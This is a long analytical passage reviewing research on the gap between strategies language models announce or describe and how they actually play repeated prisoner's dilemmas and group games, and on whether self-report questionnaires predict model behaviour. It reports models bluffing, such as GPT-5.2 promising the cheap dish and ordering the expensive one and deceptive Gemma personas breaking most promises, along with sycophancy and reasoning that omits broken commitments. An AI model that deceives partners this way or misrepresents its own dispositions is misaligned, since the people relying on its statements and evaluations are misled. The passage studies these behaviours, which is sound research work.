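A general description of a strategy can leave cases out. For example, a model's statement that it would reciprocate doesn't specify its move after both players defect. A question about one round requires a specific move but usually leaves the model no room to reason. In experiments by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, changing only whether Llama-3 70B had room to reason reversed its play.

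Unlike a single round, a transcript can show whether a partner defected unprovoked or in response to the model's own defection. But longer histories are harder to use. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) told models that their opponent was one of two types, each choosing move A with a known probability. They then estimated from a model's internal state how likely it considered each type. In early rounds, Llama 3.1 70B shifted its belief about the opponent's type after each move by about as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires, but in later rounds it shifted too little.

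In a live game, the situations a model faces depend on its own moves and its opponent's. If researchers write a transcript instead, they can attribute to the model moves it would never make. For example, to test what models infer about an opponent, Sobotka and colleagues simulated up to 30 rounds between two random players and presented one player's moves to the model as its own.

### When people decide in advance

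Experimental economists have long compared similar ways of asking people for their choices. In the *strategy method*, players state in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise, while in the direct-response method they choose only when a situation arises. The Zurich experiment on game titles used the strategy method in its contribution tables.

Brandts and Charness (2011) reviewed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had people design strategies to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in their place. Eliciting these strategies hardly affected how people behaved.

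For people, then, the interface alone often makes little difference. But people remember what they wrote down and may try to stick to it. A model that answers each question in a separate run has no memory of its other answers, so it could be less consistent.

### Five models and one past round

Pal and colleagues tested the same models with three of the four interfaces, using the same standard payoffs and the same letters, L and R, but didn't ask for general descriptions. In the main experiment, the prompt mentioned an interaction over "several rounds", gave the outcome of one past round or announced the first round, and asked for a single letter without explanation. The table shows how many of 50 answers were cooperative in each situation.

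| Model | Opening round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver cooperates except right after its partner has exploited it. Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with some chance of cooperating after the partner defects. Some of these matches are approximate. After mutual defection, Gemini cooperated less than half the time, while win-stay lose-shift always cooperates.

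The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, which they let reason at length before answering. At zero temperature, a split such as Llama's 13 out of 50 probably means that L and R were almost tied and that tiny numerical differences between runs decided the answer. Llama might cooperate at a quite different rate at a higher temperature.

One-letter answers can still reflect the structure of the game. When the prompt described a single encounter with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and Gemini cooperated 8 times out of 50. Only Llama still cooperated every time. Answers to a question that leaves out the repetition would therefore be almost the opposite of what most of these models do in the opening round of a repeated game.

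Pal and colleagues also varied x, the amount a player gives up by cooperating. Each player got 10 if both cooperated and x if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + x and the other player got 0. By the threshold formula given earlier, cooperation is sustainable if the chance of another round is at least x/10. As x rose from 1 to 9, the number of times Gemini opened by cooperating fell from 46 to 5 out of 50, and the number of times GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection fell from 49 to 24. Claude gave identical answers for every x.

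### One added sentence

Llama's inferred strategy changed when the prompt included the chance that the game would end after each round. At a 1% chance, its answers matched grim trigger. It still cooperated in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, but never in the other three situations. One of those was after exploiting its partner, where it had cooperated 49 times out of 50 in the main experiment. Its answers were almost identical when the chance of ending was 10%, 20% or 50%.

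A 1% chance of ending implies 100 rounds on average, which is probably more than "several rounds" suggests. If anything, this increased the benefit of repairing cooperation after a defection. Llama evidently responded to the presence of the sentence but hardly to the number in it. Perhaps the sentence made the prompt look more like a textbook description of a repeated game, where grim trigger is a standard example. The main text says the sentence replaced the line about several rounds, but the printed prompt keeps that line and adds the sentence below it.

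GPT-5 did respond to the chance of the game ending. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 43 times out of 50 when that chance was 1% and 9 times when it was 50%. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini are less reliable because the published counts and strategies don't match. At a 1% chance of ending, GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection in 34% of runs according to the counts and 82% according to the strategies. Llama's counts and strategies do match.

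In nine further versions, Pal and colleagues left out the chance of the game ending and added a sentence about the goal. The table gives the closest strategy for each version.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
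| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
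| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

Many of these sentences give the model a new goal, so a change of strategy is reasonable. "Maximize your own number of points" is different, because the prompt already made the final reward equal to the player's total points. Yet adding this sentence reduced opening-round cooperation by Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o from 50, 41 and 50 of 50 runs to zero. Constant defection isn't a good way to collect points from a partner who retaliates, either. If a researcher asked these models how they would play to maximise their points and then left that phrase out of the game, their stated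 and actual cooperation rates would differ by 0.82 to 1.00 in the opening round alone.

Llama stopped using generous tit-for-tat when any of the sentences about the goal or the end of the game was added. Even when told "Be a saint", Llama never cooperated after its partner had exploited it.

### A second past round

Pal and colleagues then supplied the outcomes of two past rounds. This produced 21 situations, one for the opening round, four for round two and sixteen for later rounds. They report in the main text that the answers for round two match those of the main experiment, but the counts differ for two models. After mutual defection, Llama cooperated 50 times instead of 28, and Gemini 4 times instead of 21. The prompt's wording had changed only slightly, to call the past round the first and the new one the second.

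In later rounds, the extra history often changed the models' choices. GPT-5 had never cooperated after its partner exploited it, but it did so 46 times out of 50 when it had exploited the partner in the round before that. It seemed to treat the partner's defection as fair retaliation. Llama usually cooperated after being exploited once, but never after being exploited twice in a row.

In the one-round version, Claude always cooperated after exploiting its partner. With two rounds of history, it did so only if the partner had exploited it just before that. But the histories in which it refused begin with moves that Claude would not have made, judging by its one-round answers. For example, it would have to defect after mutual cooperation, which it never did in the main experiment. Its refusals may therefore be weak evidence of how it would play.

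Llama's answers also imply different play against an opponent that always defects, depending on the question. Its answers about one past round imply that it would settle at cooperating 43% of the time. With two past rounds, they imply a repeating cycle of two cooperative moves and one defection, or 67% cooperation. With a 1% chance of the game ending, they imply 0% after the opening round. The payoffs, letters and one-letter answer format are the same in all three cases. For Claude, the implied rate falls from one half with one past round to one third with two.

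### Ten live rounds

In the live games, each of the five models played every other model and a copy of itself, making 15 games. The prompt listed every earlier move. Pal and colleagues ran the set twice, first telling the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds and then that it would last at least ten.

Every model cooperated in every round when the game's length was open, and all but GPT-5 did the same when it was fixed. In all of its fixed-length games, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other four models gave up the points that a last-round defection would have earned them.

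The models' answers to questions about single rounds predicted their play well in the situations these games reached. When asked about a round that followed mutual cooperation, the models cooperated in all 50 runs, and they did the same in the games until GPT-5 reached a known last round. Gemini cooperated in 82% of the opening-round questions and in all 12 opening rounds of the live games. With a true cooperation rate of 82%, that would happen about 9% of the time, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

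But no model ever had to respond to a defection, because the only defections came in the final round. The games therefore tested two of the five probabilities and left out the three in which the models differ most. Pal and colleagues also ran tournaments between the inferred strategies, and Claude's won 12 of 15 when each strategy also played itself. The tournament results describe live play only if the models would also follow their untested answers when playing.

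Games against suspicious tit-for-tat, the scripted opponent described earlier, would provide the missing test. This opponent exploits a cooperating model in round one, and a model that retaliates exploits it in round two. The models' answers to the one-round and two-round questions about this situation are very similar. Based on those answers, Claude and Llama would cooperate in round three, GPT-5 would cooperate about half the time, and GPT-4o and Gemini would almost always defect.

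### Strategies that run as code

Another approach is to run the stated strategy itself as a program. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in prose, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. GPT-4o turned each text into a Python program, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with no further model calls.

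As with the earlier Python declarations, the stated strategy is the one played. If the model that wrote the strategy also played live and chose different moves, either the interface changed its choices or the program misrepresented the text. Misrepresentation is a real possibility, since GPT-4o translated Claude's strategies as well as its own, and the researchers repaired faulty programs by hand when the intention was clear and replaced the rest.

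In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each model translate its own text into code. They discarded programs that crashed but kept those with strategic errors, since such mistakes are part of how the model would behave. Neither this study nor the 2025 one includes a comparison with the same models choosing move by move, so neither measures the gap between the strategies models state and the ones they play.

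Still, earlier work cited by both studies gives a reason to expect a gap between stated and played strategies. Models that chose one move at a time failed to notice simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Many of the programs from 2025, however, contained code to detect repeating patterns. A model could therefore describe a strategy that it can program but can't carry out reliably while playing, and the gap would come from a lack of skill.

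The programs also show that mutual cooperation can hide how strategies react to defection. Without mistakes, Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round against each other, just below the 3 points for constant mutual cooperation. Willis and colleagues then reversed each move with a probability of 10%. If both players always tried to cooperate, these accidents alone would lower the average to 2.89. Claude's strategies fell to 2.07 and GPT-4o's to 2.62, so most of the loss came from how the strategies reacted to defections. A test of live models could reverse moves in the same way to create situations that never arose in Pal and colleagues' games.

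The way a model is asked for a strategy can change the strategy it states, even when that strategy is then played exactly as written. When GPT-4o wrote aggressive strategies from a plain description of the game, they earned 1.81 points a round against each other. Strategies it wrote by criticising and revising a first draft earned 2.20, and those it wrote from a story, such as a trade negotiation, earned 1.65.

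In the 2026 study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies as programs for three group games, with instructions to serve either themselves or the group. Programs take little compute to run, so the researchers could test every strategy on all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player game lasting seven rounds, leaving no situation untested. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, the strategies written to serve the group cooperated in 68% of histories for Claude, 67% for GPT and 39% for Gemini.

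These rates don't predict how often the strategies would cooperate in an actual game, because the average counts every possible history equally. Three quarters of those histories lead up to the final round, where defecting is most tempting. Gemini's group-minded strategies typically cooperated only if all three other players had just done so, which is rare among all possible histories but would be normal in a group that cooperates from the start.

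### Beliefs that do not reach the move

A gap can also arise when the wording of the game stays the same. Sobotka and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B play games with two moves, A and B, and random payoffs. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model didn't know. The researchers gave the model the same rules and history, then asked for either its next move or the opponent's probabilities. They also trained a probe, a linear formula, to estimate these probabilities from the model's internal state just before it moved.

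Suppose a model says that its opponent plays A 70% of the time and B otherwise. Playing A earns the model 2 points against A and 8 against B, so it can expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points. Playing B earns it 6 points against A and 3 against B, so it can expect 5.1. If the model then plays A, it has not acted on its stated belief, even though the description of the game did not change.

In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the belief in its internal state. The pattern was the same for the beliefs the models stated. The 95% includes small losses, because the researchers scored the probabilities of both moves, and a model that gives the worse move even a 1% chance falls short of the best response. But the conclusion held when they scored only the most likely move, and the losses were large. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance between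 random and optimal play.

Part of the cause was Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but when B was best, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. The preference remained when B was listed first, so it was for the letter rather than the position. Writing the belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced but didn't consistently raise payoffs. A model with such a preference could describe a sensible strategy in prose and then depart from it when the strategy called for the other letter.

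The result doesn't transfer directly to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best response to any belief about the partner's next move. Under this measure, all cooperation would count as a failure to act on beliefs. A suitable test would have to ask the model how its partner will react in later rounds. Even in the random games, the prompt said that players may adapt their strategies, which gave a model some reason to consider later rounds.

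Sobotka and colleagues repeated their experiments on beliefs with a story about two chief executives, and the models' internal states still generally held more accurate information than their answers. They conclude that their findings don't depend on the abstract presentation of the games. But they didn't use the story when comparing beliefs and payoffs, so it is unclear how a cover story affects the step from belief to move.

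Newer models do better. In games with two moves, GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its payoff by best responding to its stated belief only 8.5% of the time, but this rose to 28.1% in games with three. The researchers did not run this comparison for any other closed model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, showed little preference for either letter, and Claude often worked out its belief about the opponent before choosing its move.

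## Keeping to an announced strategy when the wording stays the same

Games in which players exchange messages come close to measuring a matched gap. When a model announces "I'll play A as long as you do" and then moves, the labels, payoffs and story are the same for the announcement and the move, and the model usually sees its announcement again before it moves. A mismatch between the two therefore can't come from a change of labels or cover story.

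A model that tells its partner its strategy and then doesn't follow it may have been bluffing. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a model that defects earns 5 points if its partner trusts its promise to cooperate and cooperates, but only 1 if the partner defects too. A model has no such reason to mislead when it describes its strategy privately, so a private description is better evidence of what it expects to do.

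### The rules GPT-5.2 announced to people

Anwar and Georgalos checked whether players followed the rules they announced in chat. The moves were called A (cooperate) and B (defect), and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. A program with fixed text-matching rules assigned each speaker's messages to a strategy without seeing any moves. To count as tit-for-tat, a message had to describe a one-round response to defection, such as switching to B in the next round. Grim trigger required an explicitly permanent punishment. Conditional promises that didn't say how long the punishment would last went in a separate category. The program matched the agreed human labels 87.4% of the time on chats that weren't used to develop it. Two human coders working separately had agreed 77.3% of the time.

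When players could chat only before the first round, 95.9% of the 268 announcements of tit-for-tat were followed by a first move that fit. When they could chat before every round, 89.6% of the 443 announcements were followed by a next move that fit. These totals pool GPT-5.2 with its human partners, but GPT-5.2 made nearly all the announcements. With repeated chat, its next move fit 390 of its 436 announcements, or 89.4%. No separate figure is available for chat before the first round, but the published shares imply that GPT-5.2 made about 250 of the 268 announcements. Only 11 first moves didn't fit, so even if all 11 were GPT-5.2's, its first move fit at least 95.6% of the time.

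These rates are limited evidence that speakers keep to their announced strategy. The first move only shows whether the speaker opens by cooperating. Over whole games, moves fit the announced tit-for-tat in 95.8% of 1,092 rounds, but only about 16% of rounds in this treatment came after a defection, and in the rest a tit-for-tat player cooperates. If that share also holds for these games, and all the mismatches came after a defection, moves would have fit tit-for-tat in only about 73% of the rounds that tested it.

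Threats seem to have been less reliable. In 108 cases, a speaker threatened to punish defection and the partner had defected in the previous round. The speaker then chose B in only half of them. The study's abstract attributes this to the human participants, but GPT-5.2 wrote about 544 of the 558 threats in this treatment. People could account for at most about 14 of the 108 cases, so GPT-5.2 chose B in between about 43% and 57% of its own cases.

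Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the threats were largely bluff. However, they scored the move right after the message, while the partner's defection came before it. A threat such as "if you play B, I'll switch to B next round" applies to future defections, so a model that makes this threat after a defection and then plays A has acted consistently with it. A fairer test would score the model's move in the round after the partner's next defection.

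Before the first round, GPT-5.2 announced tit-for-tat in 51% of chats, grim trigger in 17%, and a conditional rule with no stated length of punishment in 28%. The strategies estimated from its moves were 47% tit-for-tat and 43% grim trigger. The two sets of figures would nearly agree if GPT-5.2 usually punished permanently when it hadn't stated a length, but too few rounds followed a defection to tell whether it did.

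### Promises that the models did not make

Models broke their announcements far more often in other experiments. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. In three of the games, players have two moves and choose whether to volunteer for a task that lowers their own payoff, whether to order an expensive dish when the bill is split, or whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it is less than half full. In the other three, players choose a number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to catch from a shared lake.

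The models hadn't made these announcements, though. The prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its move. The researchers assigned every possible announcement so that all models would face the same opportunities. This makes the models easier to compare, but the 56.6% is not a say-do gap, because the models never stated the strategy they departed from.

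The rate is also lower than it would be if the models had ignored their assigned announcements. A model that ignored its announcement would depart from it half the time in the games with two moves and five times out of six in the games with six, or 66.7% of the time on average. GPT-5 Mini's average was also 66.7%, which suggests that it gave its announcement no weight. Seven of the other eight models had lower rates, down to 29.4% for Qwen3 30B, so they must have given theirs some weight.

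Models also broke their announcements more often when they stood to gain. When a model could gain from a break without hurting the group, it did so 72.9% of the time. When it could gain only at the group's expense, the rate was 38.4%. Breaks that helped the group but not the model occurred in 27.7% of the cases where they were possible, and breaks that helped neither in 19.3%. Part of the difference between the first two rates may come from the games themselves. In the volunteering and bar games, a model can never gain at the group's expense, while in the bill-splitting game it can gain only that way.

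The researchers had GPT-5.1 rate whether each model's reasoning acknowledged the break. In about half of the 20,428 broken announcements, the reasoning didn't mention the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement but not the change. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without expressing any awareness of it. By their own counts, this is true of most breaks in only four of the nine models (GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2). The prompt also asked for only "brief reasoning", so a model could have detected the conflict without writing about it.

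### Private plans and public announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models plan privately and then make their own announcements in repeated versions of the same six games. When five copies of GPT-5.2 shared a restaurant bill, they broke 96.7% of their announcements, promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. In at least 96% of these cases, the private plan had already named the expensive dish.

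GPT-5.2's private plan therefore predicted its move about 93% of the time, and its public announcement about 3% of the time, under the same rules and labels. Its say-do gap in this game is close to the maximum when measured from its announcements and close to zero when measured from its plans.

The design probably made the plans look somewhat more accurate, because the prompt repeated each model's plan before it moved and the model could copy the planned action. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Without that hint, a model might bluff less.

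A gap between announcements and moves can also disappear without any change in play. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played in the same group, both defected by ordering the expensive dish in every round. In the first round, they announced the cheap dish about 90% of the time, but by the fourth they were truthfully announcing the expensive one. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation.

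A short instruction can have a similarly large effect on honesty. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with moves called Cooperate and Defect. Neutral agents, which had no motive beyond their own payoff, broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Benevolent agents, whose instructions said they did not wish to deceive, broke none. Agents with a deceptive persona broke 84%, although their instructions said only that they "may consider" misleading the opponent if it served their interest.

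The 1.1% can't be read as a matched gap, because the agents wrote each message after choosing their move. The prompt reminded them of the choice, so a neutral agent only had to report it. The researchers also measured how much each message revealed about the sender's next move. This was about 0.5 bits for neutral and benevolent agents and 0.02 for deceptive ones. One bit is enough to predict a choice between two equally likely moves with certainty.

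The same study collected statements that would be much more useful for measuring the gap between stated and played strategies. Before the first round, each agent privately wrote down the strategy it intended to follow. The prompt repeated the game's rules text and told the agent that its opponent would never see the statement and that the agent itself would never get it back. Tirapongprasert and colleagues don't report how the agents' play compared with these statements.

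That comparison would come closer to measuring a matched gap than any of the announcements do, because the agent would have no audience to bluff and no plan to copy, and the moves would have the same names in the declaration and the game. The game also flipped each move with 10% probability, which would create many of the defections that ordinary games between cooperative models lack. A researcher could translate each declaration into the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy and compare them with the moves the agent intended before any flip.

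In the existing results, neutral agents without messages played like harsh versions of tit-for-tat, including one that answers each defection with two of its own. After mutual defection, they returned to cooperation only 9% of the time. If these agents had declared a forgiving strategy, neither the labels nor bluffing could explain the gap between their declaration and their play, but it could still come from the difference between describing a strategy and choosing one move at a time, or from the agents switching strategies during the game. Only the neutral agents would allow a clean comparison, because the declarations were based on the rules alone, without the benevolent or deceptive instructions.

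### When "cooperate" means Option A

With neutral labels, a model has to keep track of which label means what. In the experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Option A was defection and Option B was cooperation, and the payoffs were penalties. In one version, each player got a penalty of 2 if both chose B and 6 if both chose A. If only one chose A, that player got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers specified the outcome of a past round, let two copies of a model decide whether to apologise and exchange messages, and then asked each copy for its next move.

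Conciliatory messages predicted the next move well for some models but not for others. When a model apologised after being the only player to defect, GPT-5.5 cooperated in the next round in about 96% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 99%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 73% and Mistral Large 3 in 48%. These figures don't measure broken commitments, because apologising doesn't amount to promising to cooperate. Some messages did contain a proposal, though. In one trial, Mistral wrote "Let's cooperate next round", and both copies then defected.

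This apparent broken promise may have come from Mistral attaching the word "cooperate" to the wrong option, as Claude did when it proposed to "cooperate with OptionA". In a second experiment, the models could also take on part of their partner's penalty. In all 30 trials where Mistral had cooperated and its partner had defected, Mistral apologised, expressed hope for future cooperation and encouraged both players to choose A. It then chose A itself every time. This matched the option it had proposed, but A meant defecting, so its choice contradicted the cooperation it had said it hoped for.

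Bluffing probably doesn't explain these 30 trials. A player who plans to choose A wants the partner to choose B, because that reduces the player's penalty from 6 to 0, so a competent bluffer would have recommended B. Ufeoshi and colleagues leave open whether Mistral was trying to persuade its partner, misreading the payoffs or choosing inconsistently, but its advice fits a misreading better than deliberate deception.

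Claude made a similar mistake. After a round of mutual cooperation, it suggested that both players choose A to reduce their penalties. In all three versions of the game, both players get a higher penalty when they both choose A than when they both choose B, so the advice was wrong whatever Claude meant by cooperation.

The letters may not be the only cause of the confusion. If a model mistakes the penalties for points to be won, mutual A looks better than mutual B, because 6 is more than 2. Claude's message referred to penalties, so it had not forgotten what the numbers were, but it could still have treated the higher number as better. Two further versions of the experiment could separate these causes, one that calls the moves Cooperate and Defect but keeps the penalties, and one that keeps the letters but expresses the payoffs as points.

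### Sorting the mismatches

The mismatches fall into four groups, which call for different tests.

| Kind of mismatch | What happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | The model planned a different move from the one it announced | Compare a private plan with the move |
| Confusion over labels | The model attached the wrong meaning to an option | Ask which option helps the partner, or rename the options |
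| Revision | The model changed its mind after learning something new | Check what it learned between the statement and the move |
| Unexplained | None of these accounts fits | Repeat the trial and check how the software recorded the answer |

The clearest cases of bluffing are GPT-5.2's promises to order the cheap dish and the deceptive Gemma agents' promises to cooperate. Neither shows that the model misjudged its own strategy. The best example of confusion is Mistral's 30 recommendations of Option A.

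GPT-5.2 probably revised its choices after announcing them in the volunteering game, where it had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. The models announced their moves one after another and saw all the announcements before acting, so a model that had offered to volunteer could learn that another had offered too and avoid the cost by holding back. The share of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to at least 33% by the fifth, which Shi and colleagues attribute to GPT-5.2 learning to rely on other volunteers. If this explanation is right, most of the breaks should occur when another player had offered to volunteer, but the researchers don't report whether they did.

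Some revisions may not contradict the original strategy. A model might plan to volunteer unless somebody else does, announce that it will volunteer, and later hold back. The researchers would record this as a broken commitment because they compared a single announced action with a single move. Similarly, some of GPT-5.2's threats to punish people may have looked empty because it chose to offer a fresh start after a defection.

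Llama 4 Maverick's behavior is harder to explain. In the restaurant game, its copies broke 98.4% of their announcements, saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They had usually planned this rather than changed their minds, and the labels "cheap" and "expensive" leave little room for confusion. A bluff should benefit the bluffer if others believe it, but a diner gains nothing obvious by making the others expect a larger bill.

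Some of Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour was also unexplained when it could take on part of its partner's penalty. After a round in which only Claude had defected, it offered to do this in 14 of 30 trials, but defected again in 9 of those 14. In at least one of those 9, it had also recommended mutual A, so confusion explains part of the pattern. The remaining cases seem odd as bluffs because the offers meant taking on penalty points, although the experiment ended before the adjusted penalties could affect further play.

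*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* includes an example of a mismatch within a single answer. Qwen3 30B was assigned an announcement that it would catch no fish. In its reasoning, it concluded that keeping this commitment was the best choice, but its recorded move was to catch five. Either the model contradicted its own conclusion or the software recorded the wrong number, and the printed example doesn't show which.

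## Questionnaires about attitudes and values

Studies that use questionnaires vary how researchers ask a model about itself, for instance how specific the question is or whether "it depends" counts as an answer, and compare the answers with what the model does in a separate task. Few of these tasks are games. But most experiments with games vary the game and keep the question the same, so the questionnaire studies test more directly whether a gap between what a model says and what it does comes from how the question is asked.

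### Self-descriptions that fail to predict behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a real gap. They gave twelve models a questionnaire on self-regulation and one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. In another, which measured sycophancy (the tendency to give in to other people's opinions), they answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after a user disagreed. Other tasks tested stereotyped associations and honesty about confidence.

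Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists expect from people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was the only model clearly above chance. However, matching the human direction is a stricter test than whether a model's answers predict its behaviour. If a model that called itself cautious reliably turned over more cards, its answers would still predict its behaviour, but in the opposite direction to the one expected from people.

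Han and colleagues' results with personas are stronger evidence of a gap. They told the models to be agreeable in both the questionnaire and the sycophancy task. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but the instruction had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in. Since the persona was present in both tasks, a mismatch in the instructions can't explain the difference. Personas can change behaviour in other tasks, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing only the layout of a persona reversed GPT-5.2's play.

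*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matched the question and the task more closely. The researchers took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires and reworded each as a rule for giving advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented". Gemini 3 then turned each statement into scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions, only one of which fits the statement. The researchers kept the 2,262 scenarios that three human checkers had all approved. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, they paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

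Twenty-five models rated the statements and advised the users. The comparison uses only scenarios that divided human opinion, because in a one-sided case even a cautious adviser may have to recommend acting fast. On a scale from 1 to 7, every model rated itself below 4 for impulsiveness, yet most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

This contrast is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the middle of a rating scale is not equivalent to half of a set of dilemmas. A model can sincerely favour thinking before acting and still advise acting quickly in 55% of cases that split human opinion. The stronger evidence is that the ratings often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive or empathetic. Even within one model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with advice that fitted it less. However, the formats still differed,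 since the models rated general statements on a scale but had to give their advice in at most two sentences and commit to one action. Without that rule, most of them hedged.

### Questions about one behaviour

Perhaps the questions were too broad. In people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intentions to do a specific thing predict it much better, at about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's attitudes, the social pressure they perceive and their sense of control shape their intentions, which in turn predict what they do. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, whereas a specific item asks whether it intends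 to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

The study tested 11 models on four tasks covering risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. In the honesty task, the models rated their confidence in a factual answer, then rated it again when they reviewed the answer. The implicit bias task measured how strongly the models associated social groups with stereotypes. In the most favourable condition, the model received the questions and the task in the same conversation, but without any instruction to act in line with its answers.

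There, the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across three tasks, excluding implicit bias. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

But the scoring also favoured the specific questions. Each model answered them about two policies per task, such as judging independently and deferring when unsure, and the researchers scored its behaviour by how well it fitted each policy. Suppose a model always rates independence at 6 and deference at 2, and never defers. Its behaviour fits the first policy completely and the second not at all, so the correlation between its ratings and its behaviour scores is 1, even though neither its ratings nor its behaviour ever changed. A Big Five trait can't benefit in this way because it refers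 to neither policy.

To remove this advantage, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a model that preferred one policy more strongly also showed a larger difference in behaviour between the two policies. For risk-taking, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46, so stronger preferences did go with larger differences in behaviour. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.47 to −0.02, so which policy the questions mentioned mattered, but how strongly the model endorsed it made no measurable difference.

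### Shared and separate conversations

When what a model says about itself matches what it does, something stable from its training may be shaping both, or the model may be copying what it has just read or said. *Alignment Revisited* had already warned about copying, because a model asked about its principles and then given a dilemma in the same chat often acts consistently with them. Moving the task to a new conversation should remove a match that comes from copying but not one that comes from training.

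Kocielnik and colleagues did this while keeping the temperature, random seed and system prompt the same. The table shows the correlation between answers and behaviour in each setting. The second-to-last column shows how well the answers matched across the two settings, and the last column shows how well the behaviour matched.

| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of answers | Stability of behaviour |
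|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared because the behaviour changed. After answering questions about judging independently, the models kept their own opinion in almost every case, whereas several of them gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a fresh conversation. The questions had in effect worked as an instruction, so a safety test that put the interview and the task in one conversation would make these models look far more resistant to pressure than they are.

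Most of the link for honesty remained in separate conversations, which is consistent with a common cause. But few models were near the average correlation of 0.53. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's overall correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14 despite its high correlation for honesty.

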